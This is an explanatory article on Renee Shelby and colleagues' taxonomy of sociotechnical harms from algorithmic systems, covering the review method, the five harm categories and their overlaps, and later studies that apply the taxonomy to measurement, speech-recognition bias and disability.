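# Renee Shelby's taxonomy of sociotechnical harms from algorithmic systems

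## Who made the taxonomy, for what purpose, and from what evidence?

Renee Shelby, who researches responsible AI (how AI systems affect people and how to make them less harmful) at Google, is the lead author of a taxonomy of the harms that software such as search engines, hiring tools and image generators can do. For *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) read 172 publications, most of them from computing research, and sorted the harms they found into five categories: representational, allocative, quality-of-service, interpersonal and societal. They wrote for people who build and assess such software, who often have to work out what might go wrong before anybody has used it.

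The team posted the work as a preprint in October 2022 and presented the final text in August 2023 at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society in Montréal. In February 2023, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) described their review method somewhat differently in *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*.

### Shelby and the co-authors

Shelby's earliest entries on dblp, an online bibliography of computer science, date from 2021 and concern technology against sexual violence. Shelby wrote two of these articles with Kathryn Henne and Jenna Imad Harb. *The Datafication of #MeToo* covers anti-violence technologies, whiteness and racial capitalism, and *Whiteness in and through data protection* covers anti-violence apps and #MeToo bots. Shelby wrote a third article, *Technology, Sexual Violence, and Power-Evasive Politics*, alone.

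The taxonomy draws on this early work. Shelby and colleagues cite the solo article, and one that Henne led, for the view that design decisions, social norms and power together produce harm, along lines such as gender and race. The taxonomy also lists technology-facilitated violence under interpersonal harm. Shelby has continued to study the subject. Google Research's *Renee Shelby* page lists a survey of 7,231 people in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States about sexual deepfakes made without the subject's consent.

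Shelby listed two affiliations on the taxonomy paper, Google Research and the JusTech Lab at the Australian National University, where Henne also worked. Of her other nine co-authors, AJung Moon was at McGill University and Shalaleh Rismani was at both McGill and Google Research. The remaining seven were at Google: Jess Gallegos, Emilio Garcia, Paul Nicholas, Negar Rostamzadeh, Andrew Smart, Gurleen Virk and N'Mah Yilla-Akbari. Nine of the eleven authors were therefore affiliated with Google, which builds many of the kinds of system the taxonomy covers.

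### Harm, hazard and risk

An algorithmic system is software that ranks, classifies, predicts, recommends or generates, together with the setting in which people use it. The definition includes the setting because the same software can affect people very differently depending on how it is used. Face matching is convenient for unlocking a phone, but using it to pick out a suspect can put the wrong person in jail.

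A sociotechnical harm is an adverse lived experience that a deployed system and the social conditions around it produce together. Under this definition, what happens to a person whom a classifier misclassifies may be a harm, but the classifier's error rate alone is not. The harm may also occur far from the software. Shelby and colleagues take from Emanuel Moss and Jacob Metcalf the point that harms travel through social systems, for instance through a judge's decision or a policy recommendation. They conclude that technical fixes alone cannot remedy such harms, since part of the cause is social.

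The definition also explains why the team pays so much attention to marginalized communities, meaning groups that face structural social exclusion. If harm depends partly on social conditions, people already disadvantaged by those conditions can be expected to experience more of it, and the team cites computing research that has documented this pattern.

Harm is distinct from hazard and risk. A hazard is a condition of a system that can lead to harm. A risk, in the usual engineering sense, combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Suppose a company trains speech-recognition software mostly on one dialect. The gap in the training data is a hazard. The chance that speakers of other dialects will get bad transcripts, combined with how bad the effects on them would be, is a risk. The harm occurs when the software garbles an applicant's recorded job interview and the employer rejects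 the applicant. Shelby's later work with Rismani on safety engineering follows a similar order. The abstract on Google Research's page says they look for failures and hazards that pose social and ethical risks.

Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024) found in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* that the overwhelming majority of articles on algorithmic harm don't define it. A team comparing what the review's 172 publications mean by harm must therefore often infer the meaning from how an author uses the word.

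### What earlier taxonomies did well and missed

Many lists of harms already existed in 2022. Shelby and colleagues saw this as a problem because each list had a narrow purpose and different groups of practitioners used different words for similar harms. Someone who had to check a whole product could not easily tell which lists to consult or whether two of them described the same thing. Large generative models made this worse, since one model may perform many tasks in many settings. In *The Social Life of Algorithmic Harms*, Metcalf, Moss and Singh (2023) complained instead that the vocabulary was too small. They wrote that surveillance, bias and opacity had become the watchwords but covered only a small share of the ways in which AI systems do damage. The two complaints are compatible, since a field can have dozens of specialist lists while its public discussion is limited to three topics.

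Many earlier taxonomies covered a single domain, such as online content, social media, cyberattacks, cyberbullying or the abuse of people at particular risk online. A taxonomy limited to one domain can include details about who does what to whom, and under which norms. Those details do not carry over well to other domains, and many systems are used in several. Object-detection models, for example, appear in surveillance cameras, self-driving cars and accessibility tools.

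Other researchers grouped risks by type of model. Laura Weidinger and colleagues listed the risks of language models in 2022, and there were similar lists for image captioning. These lists are very useful to an engineer working on one model, because they identify the computational problems that kind of model tends to have. They are less useful to people working further downstream on products such as social media or search engines, because these products run several kinds of model at once and much of the harm depends on how people use the results.

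Other taxonomies list the ways a system can fail. In a 2021 review of algorithm audits, Jack Bandy grouped the problematic behaviors into discrimination, distortion, exploitation and misjudgment. Auditors can use such a list to decide what to test and to look for the design choices and training data behind a problem. But it often includes little about who or what gets hurt.

The team wanted a general list that starts from the harm, regardless of the domain, model or failure behind it. They meant it to complement specialist lists, and they refer readers to those where they exist. They also acknowledge that any classification draws attention to what it names and away from what it leaves out.

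### How the review worked

The team chose a scoping review, a literature review that maps what a field has said on a subject without pooling results or estimating effects. They began with three research questions: what harms researchers have described at the level of the individual, the community and society; where researchers agree on types of harm; and what the gaps suggest for future work.

Shelby's team searched the ACM Guide to Computing Literature, a bibliographic database, using eight terms. Five put "AI", "ML" (machine learning), "data", "algorithmic" or "sociotechnical" before "harm". The other three were "representational harm", "allocative harm" and "harm(s) taxonomy". The search returned 118 records, or 85 after the team removed duplicates. They then followed the citations in those papers, which led them to sociology and to work that discusses harm in other words. They also used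 their own knowledge and contacts to find material from bodies such as the standards agency NIST, the research institute Data & Society and the AI Incident Database. These additions brought in 125 sources, for a total of 210. The team kept sources that discussed both algorithmic technologies and harms or adverse impacts from them. They excluded 38 that did not fit or whose full text they could not get, leaving 172.

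About six in ten of the 210 candidates came from citations and targeted searches outside the main database. This is normal for a scoping review, and it probably helped the team find a lot of relevant work that does not use their search terms. Because of this, another team could run the same eight searches and end up with a noticeably different collection.

In the next step, which reviewers call charting, two researchers independently read every source in full and recorded its year, venue and definition or framing of harm in a spreadsheet. They gave each new kind of harm a code and logged each time it recurred. They stopped looking for sources when further reading no longer produced new themes, which qualitative researchers call theoretical saturation. Charting ended in July 2022. Saturation is a sensible stopping rule. It suggests that more papers of the same sort would have added little,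 but it doesn't show what other sorts of source would have added.

Shelby and colleagues built their categories by first merging codes that meant the same thing, such as "physical harm" and "physical injury". They then clustered the codes by context, for instance putting online stalking and the sharing of explicit images without consent under the provisional heading "hate, harassment, and violence". Where the publications in a cluster used one term much more often than others, they named the category after it. They went through the clustering three times, refining the wording and examples for practitioners who know little about harms, and kept the number of main categories small for the same readers.

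Three of the five categories, representational, allocative and quality-of-service harm, took their names from the literature, where researchers already agreed closely on what the terms meant. The first two had dominated machine-learning work on the subject since 2017. The team also had many descriptions of stalking, lost privacy, misinformation, election interference and environmental damage, but no agreed headings for them, so it developed the categories of interpersonal and societal harm while sorting the material. Readers can expect "allocative harm" to mean roughly the same thing in other papers, but "interpersonal harm" is more the team's own construction, so it helps to check what it includes before comparing it with anything else.

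The search terms included "allocative harm" and "representational harm," so the search was bound to bring in papers that use them. The team had good reason to include the field's two best-known terms, but part of the consensus they report on those two categories may come from the way they searched. This concern doesn't apply to quality-of-service harm, which was not a search term.

The authors sorted the 172 sources using reflexive thematic analysis, a method based on the assumption that researchers' standpoints affect how they read the material. They discussed their disagreements openly as they worked. Researchers with different backgrounds could read the same sources carefully and categorize the harms differently.

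### A consultation in one version and not in the other

In the version of February 2023, Shelby and colleagues describe a review in six stages, of which the sixth is a consultation with practitioners. Four of the authors met in person with four groups between April and September 2022, finishing the month before the preprint went online:

- product and program managers in responsible AI
- software engineers working on fairness in machine learning
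- researchers who deal with product policy
- AI ethicists and social scientists

The researchers recruited participants through their own networks. They walked each group through the taxonomy, asked whether it would fit into the participants' work, and invited them to try it on real or imagined projects and look for gaps. The participants suggested references and wording changes. In response, the team clarified when a harm comes directly from an AI system, how it relates to existing social conditions, and when people deliberately use technology for violence.

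Shelby and colleagues report the same search terms and numbers in both versions, but in the conference text of August 2023 they describe five stages and no consultation. The difference matters mainly to anyone claiming that practitioners helped shape the taxonomy or found it useful, because the support for that claim is in the earlier version. That support consists of reactions from people who already had some connection to the authors, which are good evidence about unclear wording but weaker evidence about how well the taxonomy would work for people without that connection.

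### What 172 publications can show

The corpus consists of research written by July 2022, most of it recent work by computing researchers. In the February 2023 version, Shelby and colleagues count 79 conference papers, 56 journal articles and 38 items of gray literature (preprints, reports and other work outside journals and conference proceedings). These add up to 173, one more than the stated total. About 91% of the conference papers came from venues of the ACM, the main professional society for computing. Roughly two-thirds of the corpus dated from 2020 to 2022. The corpus predates the research on harm that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

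The authors acknowledge that the publications are mostly in English and reflect mainly Western perspectives, and that focusing on scholarly work leaves out advocacy by communities that have organized around the design and use of these systems. Where they could, they prioritized harms as marginalized communities describe them. But most of those descriptions came through researchers, who may put things differently from the people they interviewed, and researchers may have missed some harms entirely.

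This is decent evidence of which harms researchers recognize, what they call them and where they agree. It cannot show how common or severe any harm is, because a count of papers measures researchers' attention, which depends on funding, conference themes and what is easy to study. A harm that few papers discuss may be rare, or it may be common among people whom few researchers have asked. Shelby and colleagues warn against using the taxonomy to quantify how much harm a system could do, and against treating it as a complete list. They suspect, for example, that the literature covers too little about cultural harms and quality-of-service harms.

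## What kinds of harm does the taxonomy list, and where do they overlap?

Shelby and colleagues split their five categories of harm into twenty sub-types. The table below lists the sub-types and the number of codes in each category before the team merged similar codes.

| Category | What the system does | Sub-types | Initial codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational | Reinforces the subordination of social groups in how it depicts or classifies people | Stereotyping; demeaning social groups; erasing social groups; alienating social groups; denying people the opportunity to self-identify; reifying essentialist social categories | 14 |
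| Allocative | Withholds opportunities, resources or information from marginalized groups in areas that affect material well-being | Opportunity loss; economic loss | 11 |
| Quality-of-service | Works worse for some groups of people than for others | Alienation; increased labor; service or benefit loss | 10 |
| Interpersonal | Damages relations between people or communities, or a person's agency, health, safety or privacy | Loss of agency or social control; technology-facilitated violence; diminished health and well-being; privacy violations | 66 |
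| Societal | Contributes to large-scale damage to knowledge, culture, politics, the economy or the environment | Information harms; cultural harms; political and civic harms; macro socio-economic harms; environmental harms | 68 |

The 2022 preprint has a third level, which the team calls "specific harms". Under increased labor, it lists the extra effort of making a technology work as intended, having to adapt to it because of one's identity (for instance by changing how one speaks), and the time lost when it fails. Under privacy violations, it lists unwanted inferences, feeling surveilled, loss of the right to be forgotten, data collection without consent, and attacks such as identity theft. A product reviewer can more easily answer a question about a specific harm, such as "Could this product infer something its users would rather keep private?", than one about the whole sub-type, such as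 "Does this product violate privacy?" The team expects people who write general policy to work mostly with the upper levels and engineers who build test datasets to need the lower ones.

### Representational, allocative and quality-of-service harm

Representational harm arises through a system's training data, the categories its designers choose and the assumptions they make about people. As one example of stereotyping, Shelby and colleagues cite an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" that returned a disproportionate number of pictures of Black women. A search engine demeaned a group by showing ads containing the word "arrest" more often for Black-identifying first names than for white-identifying ones. Erasure is harder to spot because something is missing. In one case, a woman planning her wedding to another woman searched for lesbian weddings and kept getting pictures of straight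 ones.

Two of the sub-types, denying people the opportunity to self-identify and reifying essentialist social categories, are easy to confuse. Software that guesses gender from a face can do both at once. It denies a non-binary person the opportunity to self-identify when it labels them "male" or "female" without asking. It also reifies the categories when it compares each face with a male or female template, because this treats something partly social as a fact of nature. It would still reify them if everyone had agreed to the scan and the software had guessed the gender each person would have given.

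Allocative harm usually involves a decision, such as who sees an apartment listing or whose résumé reaches a recruiter. When advertisers target housing ads by race, for example, some people see fewer homes they could rent or buy. Economic loss is the more directly financial sub-type. The team's examples include video platforms whose software cuts off advertising income when it finds certain words in a title. Some of those words have several meanings, and the penalties fall disproportionately on queer and trans creators and creators of color. These losses can lead to further losses when a pricing or lending system uses income and education as criteria, because past inequality then affects the next decision.

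Quality-of-service harm arises when developers optimize a system for some users and it works less well for others, even if the system makes no decision about anyone. Shelby's team considers it especially likely when the input is a face or a voice. In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) traced some speech recognition errors to pronunciation, such as saying "pen" like "pin". They tested four commercial systems in 2022 with only four speakers from each ethnic group, so their account of the cause is more useful than their exact error rates.

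The three quality-of-service sub-types describe how a failure affects the user, who gets frustrated, works harder to make the product function, and may still get less out of it. In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) found that frustration and extra work were common among the 215 speakers of underrepresented dialects they surveyed in Atlanta, Miami Beach, Tucson and the Gulf Coast. Most felt that voice technology ignored their cultural background and required constant adjustment. Participants described switching dialects and over-pronouncing words. Many understood that developers had not built the products with them in mind, yet they often blamed themselves when the products failed. The survey has no comparison group of mainstream-dialect speakers, so it cannot show how much worse the participants' experience was than other users'. It does document effort and self-blame that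 an error rate does not measure.

### Interpersonal and societal harm

Interpersonal harm occurs when a technology enables people to harm one another, or when it damages a person's sense of self and control. In one of the team's examples, a woman who had left a controlling partner later found her car's air conditioning turning off while she drove. She called customer support and discovered that a second person was connecting to the car through its app. Interpersonal harm can also occur without anyone intending it, as when another woman kept getting ads for maternity clothes after a miscarriage and had no way to tell the app to stop.

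Societal harm, which Shelby and colleagues also call social system harm, tends to build up over many uses of a system, and people often feel it only indirectly. Bots can make a fringe opinion look like a consensus. Training large models takes energy, and server farms use water and leave electronic waste. A single bot or training run might do little damage, so these harms are hard to find by testing one product at a time.

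The team had to fit much more material into interpersonal and societal harm than into the other three categories. These two categories together have 134 initial codes and nine sub-types, or about fifteen codes per sub-type. Representational, allocative and quality-of-service harm together have 35 codes and eleven sub-types, or about three codes per sub-type. The sub-type "diminished health and well-being" alone covers car crashes, wrong medical inferences, damaged reputations and misgendering.

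Some of the difference probably comes from vocabulary, since researchers without agreed headings may have used many names for similar things. Even so, a report that a product risks "allocative harm" is fairly informative, while "interpersonal harm" is too broad to be very informative without the sub-type.

### One hiring system and five kinds of harm

Suppose a company asks job applicants to record their interview answers on video. Speech recognition software transcribes the answers, and another program ranks the applicants by their transcripts and sends the ranking to a recruiter.

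The quality-of-service harm is the easiest to put numbers on. Shelby and colleagues cite word error rates of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. The word error rate, as Scott and colleagues define it, is

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S, D and I are the numbers of words the software substitutes, deletes and inserts, and N is the number of words in a correct transcript. In a 200-word answer, these rates would give about 70 errors for a Black applicant and 38 for a white applicant. The figures are historical averages for five commercial systems, from a study that Allison Koenecke and colleagues published in 2020.

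*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine more recent, openly available models on recordings of people in the United States reading set sentences aloud. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group on all nine. The most accurate model overall, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had an error rate of 8.45% for Black speakers and 2.79% for white speakers, or about 17 and 6 errors in 200 words. People speak more spontaneously in interviews than when reading aloud, so a real interview might produce more errors. For the same reason, the drop from 70 errors to 17 does not measure progress since 2020.

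How large the gap is depends on the measure used. On Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the error rate for Black speakers was three times the rate for white speakers. On Wav2Vec2-large, an older design, it was only 1.6 times as high, but the rates were 41.6% for Black speakers and 26.3% for white speakers. Wav2Vec2-large is fairer by the ratio alone, but a Black applicant would get about 83 errors from it, compared with 17 from Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. Ginjala and colleagues recommend reporting both the error rates and the relative gap. Since the taxonomy defines harm as something people experience, it would be odd to prefer the model that makes about five times as many errors on Black applicants' speech.

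A supplier could also make the gap worse without noticing. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, removed layers from the part of a speech model that processes audio, a common way to make such models cheaper to run. Removing two of the 32 layers lowered the overall error rate from 21.6% to 21.1% but raised it for Black speakers from 27.2% to 28.1%, so anyone who checked only the overall rate would have seen an improvement. After the researchers removed eight layers, the rate was 51.0% for Black speakers and 26.5% for Asian speakers. In a second collection of recordings, however, gaps between accents persisted but did not clearly widen.

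The harm becomes allocative if the errors keep an applicant from getting the job. For that to happen, the software has to get something important wrong, and the ranking program or the recruiter has to rely on the uncorrected transcript. A single error could ruin an answer, though dozens of errors in small words might make no difference. In tests by Ginjala and colleagues, the model Whisper-large-v3 transcribed "grow sea monkeys", said by a speaker with an Indian accent, as "go and see what happens". A recruiter reading something like that might conclude that the applicant had not understood the question.

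Shelby and colleagues mention job application videos as a case where poor speech recognition can lead to allocative harm. People might judge an applicant by the software's mistakes even if they watched the video with subtitles. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) reports that subtitle errors lower people's evaluations of both the speaker and the content. An employer could prevent much of the allocative harm by having recruiters listen to the recordings without subtitles or transcripts, but applicants who had seen their words garbled, or had changed their accent for the software, would still have suffered the quality-of-service harm.

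The same transcripts could cause representational harm. In African American English, "she be working late" means she often works late. Liang and Wassink cite earlier research showing that speech recognition systems misinterpret or ignore this use of "be". If the software turned such sentences into nonsense, it could reinforce a stereotype of Black applicants as inarticulate. If it rewrote them in standard English, it would erase the dialect and might change the meaning.

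Interpersonal harm could arise before anyone saw a transcript. An applicant who needs the job can hardly refuse to be on camera, which is a loss of agency. If the supplier also estimated personality from the video, it would be making inferences the applicant might not want. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) cites research in which headscarves and objects in the background changed the personality scores that video analysis produced.

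If hundreds of employers bought the same software, the same people might do badly wherever they applied. The software could then add to racial inequality in employment as a whole, which would be a societal harm in a way that one applicant's rejection is not.

### How firm are the boundaries?

A single harm that fits two categories is a bigger problem for a taxonomy than one system that causes five kinds of harm. "Alienation" appears in both the representational and the quality-of-service lists. Shelby and colleagues distinguish the two. Representational alienation comes from an output, such as an image description that ignores someone's membership in a group, and quality-of-service alienation comes from using a product that fails because of who the user is. But one of their examples of the second kind is moderation software hiding the topics of creators from marginalized communities, which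 could also be described as erasure, a representational harm.

Some of the overlap arises because the categories are defined by different criteria. Allocative and quality-of-service harm depend on which groups lose out, while societal harm depends on how far the effects spread, so a harm can easily meet both criteria. For example, the team lists court transcription errors under societal harm, as damage to the legal system, and cites the same 2020 study that supplied the error rates for quality-of-service harm. The taxonomy also lists an image search for "thug" that shows mostly Black men under cultural harm, though it would fit just as well under stereotyping.

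The definition of allocative harm has a different problem because it doesn't fit its main example of economic loss. It requires that the people who lose opportunities or resources belong to historically marginalized groups. The example, which the team takes from Laura Weidinger and colleagues, is that language models may use artists' ideas without breaking copyright law and so make creative work less profitable. But artists in general are not a marginalized group in the taxonomy's sense. The team also lists damage to creative economies under macro socio-economic harm, where it fits better because that category doesn't require the people harmed to be marginalized. A strict reading of the definition would move the artists there, since counting their losses as allocative would mean counting almost any financial loss.

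The taxonomy is also somewhat ambiguous about what a harm is. Shelby's team defines it as an adverse lived experience. Increased labor clearly fits that definition, but stereotyping is something a system does, whether or not anyone has suffered from it yet. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) cite the taxonomy among works that illustrate a wider confusion, in which "harm" can mean a system's behavior, the impact of that behavior or some broader effect on society. They borrow a distinction from the philosophy of language between an act and its effect. For example, "Can you pass the salt?" is a request, and its effect is that someone passes the salt. Similarly, they treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasure as acts, and representational harm as the effect of those acts, which is to further entrench an unjust social hierarchy.

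This helps with testing, because an engineer can look for stereotypes in a model's output and leave the effects to a separate study. But it does not fix the original definition. Corvi and colleagues hold that the entrenchment happens as soon as the model produces the output, so on their view a harm can occur before anyone experiences anything.

Shelby and colleagues anticipated much of the criticism about overlap. They write that there may be "gray areas within and across harm categories", that several harms may occur in one use of a system, and that nobody should treat the taxonomy as a "final, comprehensive list". They also encourage readers to look for ways one harm contributes to another. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which Shelby co-authored, likewise notes that many measures of AI systems fit more than one of the five categories.

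This is a good reply if the aim is to help a product team think of what could go wrong, because missing a harm may be much worse than spending a few extra minutes on one that appears under two headings. Overlap is a bigger problem when people count incidents, because two reviewers could file the same incident differently and arrive at different totals. The reply also doesn't help with the example of the artists, which doesn't meet the definition of its own category.

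*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) takes a stricter approach, setting out 66 types of harm that are meant not to overlap. It tests each category by removing it, and the category passes if the remaining ones can no longer express every harm. But this only shows that each category covers something the others miss. Alienation and erasure could both pass and still both include the case of the hidden creators.

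Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, also chose to let their categories of harm overlap. They had people classify real incidents independently, then used the disagreements to revise the definitions. This is probably the better way to find out which boundaries are hard to apply in practice, and it would work on Shelby's categories too.

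Other researchers have proposed additional harms. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) describes "aspirational harm", in which a system narrows the futures people can imagine for themselves, such as by rarely showing women in leadership or prestigious professions. The paper contrasts this with representational and allocative harm, the two best-known categories. Shelby's team had already included something similar under cultural harms, where they mention technologies that restrict how people imagine possible futures.

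## How is the taxonomy used to measure and reduce harm?

Shelby and colleagues meant the taxonomy to give practitioners a shared vocabulary and prompts for impact assessments and similar reviews. They advise teams to start from a particular use of a system and consider which harms could occur. This is hardest for a new kind of product, which may have no users or even a prototype yet, but the team can at least begin with research on harms from older systems.

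Shelby and her colleagues write that they "do not offer normative guidance on identifying, evaluating, or controlling for harms", and that the taxonomy can supplement whatever process an organization already has. A team that uses it to spot a possible privacy violation still has to work out how to test for it, how serious it would be and what to do about it.

Shelby and colleagues' warning against using the taxonomy to total up a system's harm makes sense, because the categories have no common unit. Reviewers might list six possible harms for a photo app and two for software that decides welfare claims, but the welfare software could still be far worse if it leaves people unable to buy food. They also describe a paradox in which a list makes a team less dependent on what its members happen to think of, but can also discourage them from imagining harms that aren't on it.

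### What 791 measures cover

In *Measuring What Matters*, Shalaleh Rismani, Shelby and three colleagues used the five categories to identify which harms computing researchers have ways to measure. They collected 791 measures from 257 papers, counting as a measure any procedure that assigns a value to some property of an AI system, such as a fairness metric or a user survey scale. They searched two large computing databases for papers published between January 2017 and August 2023 that proposed ways to assess any of eleven ethical principles, including fairness, privacy and dignity. They added papers from citations and from three experts, and excluded robots and other embodied systems. Google funded the work.

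For each measure, the team recorded which part of the system it concerns, what property it captures, and what hazard and harm it could indicate. The HONEST score, for example, is the proportion of a language model's sentence completions that contain offensive content. It concerns the model's output and captures how harmful the text is. The hazard is that users see offensive text, and the harm is damage to their well-being. To act on the score, a developer would also need a criterion, such as a level above which the model shouldn't go on sale.

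| Harm category | Measures | Example of what a measure captures | Hazard it can signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | 231 (29.2%) | How often users accept a system's suggestions | Users rely on the system too much |
| Societal | 205 (25.9%) | How well an explanation reflects what drives a model's predictions | Explanations mislead users |
| Allocative | 198 (25.0%) | The ratio of favorable decisions for a disadvantaged group to those for an advantaged group | One group gets fewer benefits |
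| Representational | 104 (13.1%) | How strongly a model links words or images to stereotypes | The model reinforces stereotypes |
| Quality-of-service | 53 (6.7%) | The difference in accuracy between groups | The system works unevenly |

Almost half the measures (367) concern fairness, and 351 of those fall under representational, allocative or quality-of-service harm. These three categories contain only 355 measures in total, so researchers nearly always measure these harms in terms of fairness between groups. Of the 231 measures of interpersonal harm, 107 concern privacy.

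The team found no measures for technology-facilitated violence. Under societal harm, they found measures for information and environmental harms but none for cultural, political or socioeconomic ones. Because they looked for computing papers about ethical principles, they could easily have missed measures from other fields, such as surveys of stalking victims. The gap is still a problem for developers, who are likely to look for measures in the computing literature.

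Only 213 of the measures, or 26.9%, came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. Most of these criteria concern fairness and require some form of parity between groups or individuals. Exact parity is rarely feasible, so practitioners use rules of thumb. One is that a disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most advantaged group's. Suppose hiring software shortlists 40 of 100 white applicants and 28 of 100 Black applicants. The Black applicants' rate is 70% of the white applicants' rate, so the software fails the test. It would pass if it shortlisted 32 Black applicants, although a Black applicant would still be a fifth less likely than a white applicant to be shortlisted.

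Most seriously, the team found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to harm that users later experienced. A lower HONEST score is a reason to expect fewer people to see offensive text, but nobody in this literature has shown how much distress a given reduction prevents. Researchers also mostly measure at a single point in time, although many harms build up gradually. The exceptions are a few papers that track energy use or carbon emissions.

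The team has published all its coding, so others can check or redo it. The dataset contains 12,067 data points and comes with an interactive visualization, according to Google Research's *Renee Shelby* page. An engineer who wants to test for overreliance, for example, can look up how others have done it.

### Is a poor explanation a societal harm?

About a quarter of all the measures address societal harm, but most of that coverage comes from a single coding decision. The team assigned 139 of the 167 transparency measures to societal harm, and these make up about two-thirds of the category. Some of these measures test whether an explanation of a model's prediction is accurate, and others ask users whether they understand the system. The team reasoned that people who can't interpret a system, or who are misled by a bad explanation, may make misinformed decisions. The taxonomy gives this some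 support, since its example of an information harm is that many users don't understand how algorithms influence what they can see.

However, societal harm is supposed to be large-scale, and many of these measures concern one person's understanding or one model's explanations. If a bank gives a misleading explanation for refusing a loan, the immediate problem is that the applicant can't contest the decision properly. The taxonomy discusses that problem under loss of agency, which is an interpersonal harm. Moving all 139 measures there would cut the societal share from 25.9% to 8.3% and raise the interpersonal share from 29.2% to 46.8%, though some of them probably do belong under societal harm.

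The coding also depends on how the original researchers described their work. When a measure fitted several categories, Rismani's team followed the framing in the source paper. Their allocative harm category therefore includes a survey question about whether people understand how a decision was made, because the question came from work on fairness, while their societal harm category includes a very similar measure of perceived understanding. Two researchers coded the first 100 measures independently and then reached consensus, but the lead author handled most of the rest.

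The percentages are therefore a rough guide at best. The finding that nobody measures political or cultural harm is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on whether an explanation counts as interpersonal or societal.

### Applying the sub-types to disability

Rismani's team counted measures under the five main categories, but Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri (2025) worked with the sub-types in *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability*. They reviewed 76 publications from 2019 to 2023, mostly from computing venues focused on users, accessibility or AI ethics. They identified 175 instances of harm to disabled people and grouped them into 48 patterns in 22 sub-categories. An earlier version (Wang and colleagues, 2024) had the same number of patterns but 24 sub-categories.

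The reviewers found every sub-type in the original taxonomy except environmental harm in research on disabled people. This is good evidence that the taxonomy can organize research on a group it wasn't specifically designed for. It is weaker evidence that the sub-types are the natural way to divide the subject, because the reviewers were looking for them. The reviewers merged two sub-types, increased labor and service or benefit loss, because disabled people often experience them together. For example, one wheelchair user found that a computer's face-recognition software recognized their cat but usually recognized them only when they were on the floor.

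The reviewers added three patterns that they considered specific to disability:

- People may be unable to check what a system tells them. A blind person who relies on an app to identify faces could hug a stranger whom the app has mistaken for a friend.
- Organizations may rush to adopt cheap assistive technology and remove something better, for instance by replacing a human sign language interpreter with poor automatic translation.
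- Systems may reinforce the medical model of disability, which treats disability as a deficiency in a person and pays little attention to barriers in the person's surroundings.

It isn't obvious where the inability to verify output belongs in the taxonomy. Wang and colleagues call it a quality-of-service harm in their introduction but list it under interpersonal harm in their results. Both papers also quote a remark from someone frustrated that image description apps recognize only two genders. Shelby's team uses it to illustrate denying people the opportunity to self-identify, while Wang's team uses it to illustrate erasure. Because both readings are reasonable, counts of sub-types are hard to compare between studies.

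Interpersonal harm was the largest category, with 61 instances, while allocative harm made up 10%. The reviewers caution against treating these figures as real-world frequencies. They chose venues that focus on individual users' experiences, which favors harms that an individual can notice and describe. For example, a disabled applicant may never learn that software rejected their application, or why.

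The review also shows how word error rate can miss a harm. Research with Deaf and hard-of-hearing people found that punctuation errors in captions, which word error rate doesn't count, can hinder them more than spelling mistakes. One participant described the "mental effort" of following videos without punctuation. A developer could therefore improve a captioning system's word error rate without fixing the main problem for some of its users.

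Other researchers have taken less from the taxonomy. *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power* (DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein, 2024) adopts its definition of harm and mentions its five categories, but sorts its own material by how people respond to harm. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of how organizations abandon algorithms, also draws on Shelby's team for the term "algorithmic harm". These are all research uses, and while the two studies that coded material with the taxonomy show that it can organize a literature, neither followed a product team to see whether using it prevented any harm.

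### Asking people about harm

Another way to measure harm is to ask people what has happened to them. Shelby has co-written several studies of this kind, though they concern online abuse in general more than algorithmic systems.

*Who Is At Risk?* (Heung, Weizenegger and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies to report how often people experience attacks. It surveyed 5,001 US adults between December 2023 and January 2024. The polling company set quotas so that the sample matched the population on age, gender, education, race and region. Respondents said whether they had ever experienced each of ten "digital-safety attacks", such as scams, hacking and harassment, and rated how well 18 statements about their circumstances described them.

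Overall, 74% of the adults had experienced at least one attack. About half had been targeted by a scam or phishing attempt, and 41% had had an account hacked. Stalking (16.2%), physical threats (15.7%) and the sharing of private photos or information without permission (16.3%) were less common. These experiences overlap with technology-facilitated violence and privacy violations in the taxonomy. Rismani's team had found no measures of technology-facilitated violence for AI systems.

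The researchers then used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor relates to the odds of an attack while holding the others constant. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. People who felt prominent, for example because of their job, had 1.40 times the odds of having been stalked. If 15% of otherwise similar people who didn't feel prominent had been stalked, their odds would be 15/85, or about 0.18. Multiplying by 1.40 gives odds of about 0.25, or a probability of about 20%.

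Nearly half of respondents (47.9%) felt they lacked the time or money to be safer online or to recover if something went wrong, and they had higher odds of reporting four common attacks. Disabled people were more likely to report each of the ten kinds of attack. So were people who had had a personal relationship with someone who tried to harm them, but that result is partly circular because the survey statement itself describes harm or attempted harm.

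Heung and colleagues note that nobody has validated their questions about risk factors and that they didn't ask when or how often the attacks happened, so it's unclear whether the risk factors came before the attacks. For example, someone might feel they can't afford to recover from an attack because a scammer has already taken their savings. The survey also can't show how much an algorithm contributed. A stalker might have found a victim through a recommendation system or already known the victim's email address.

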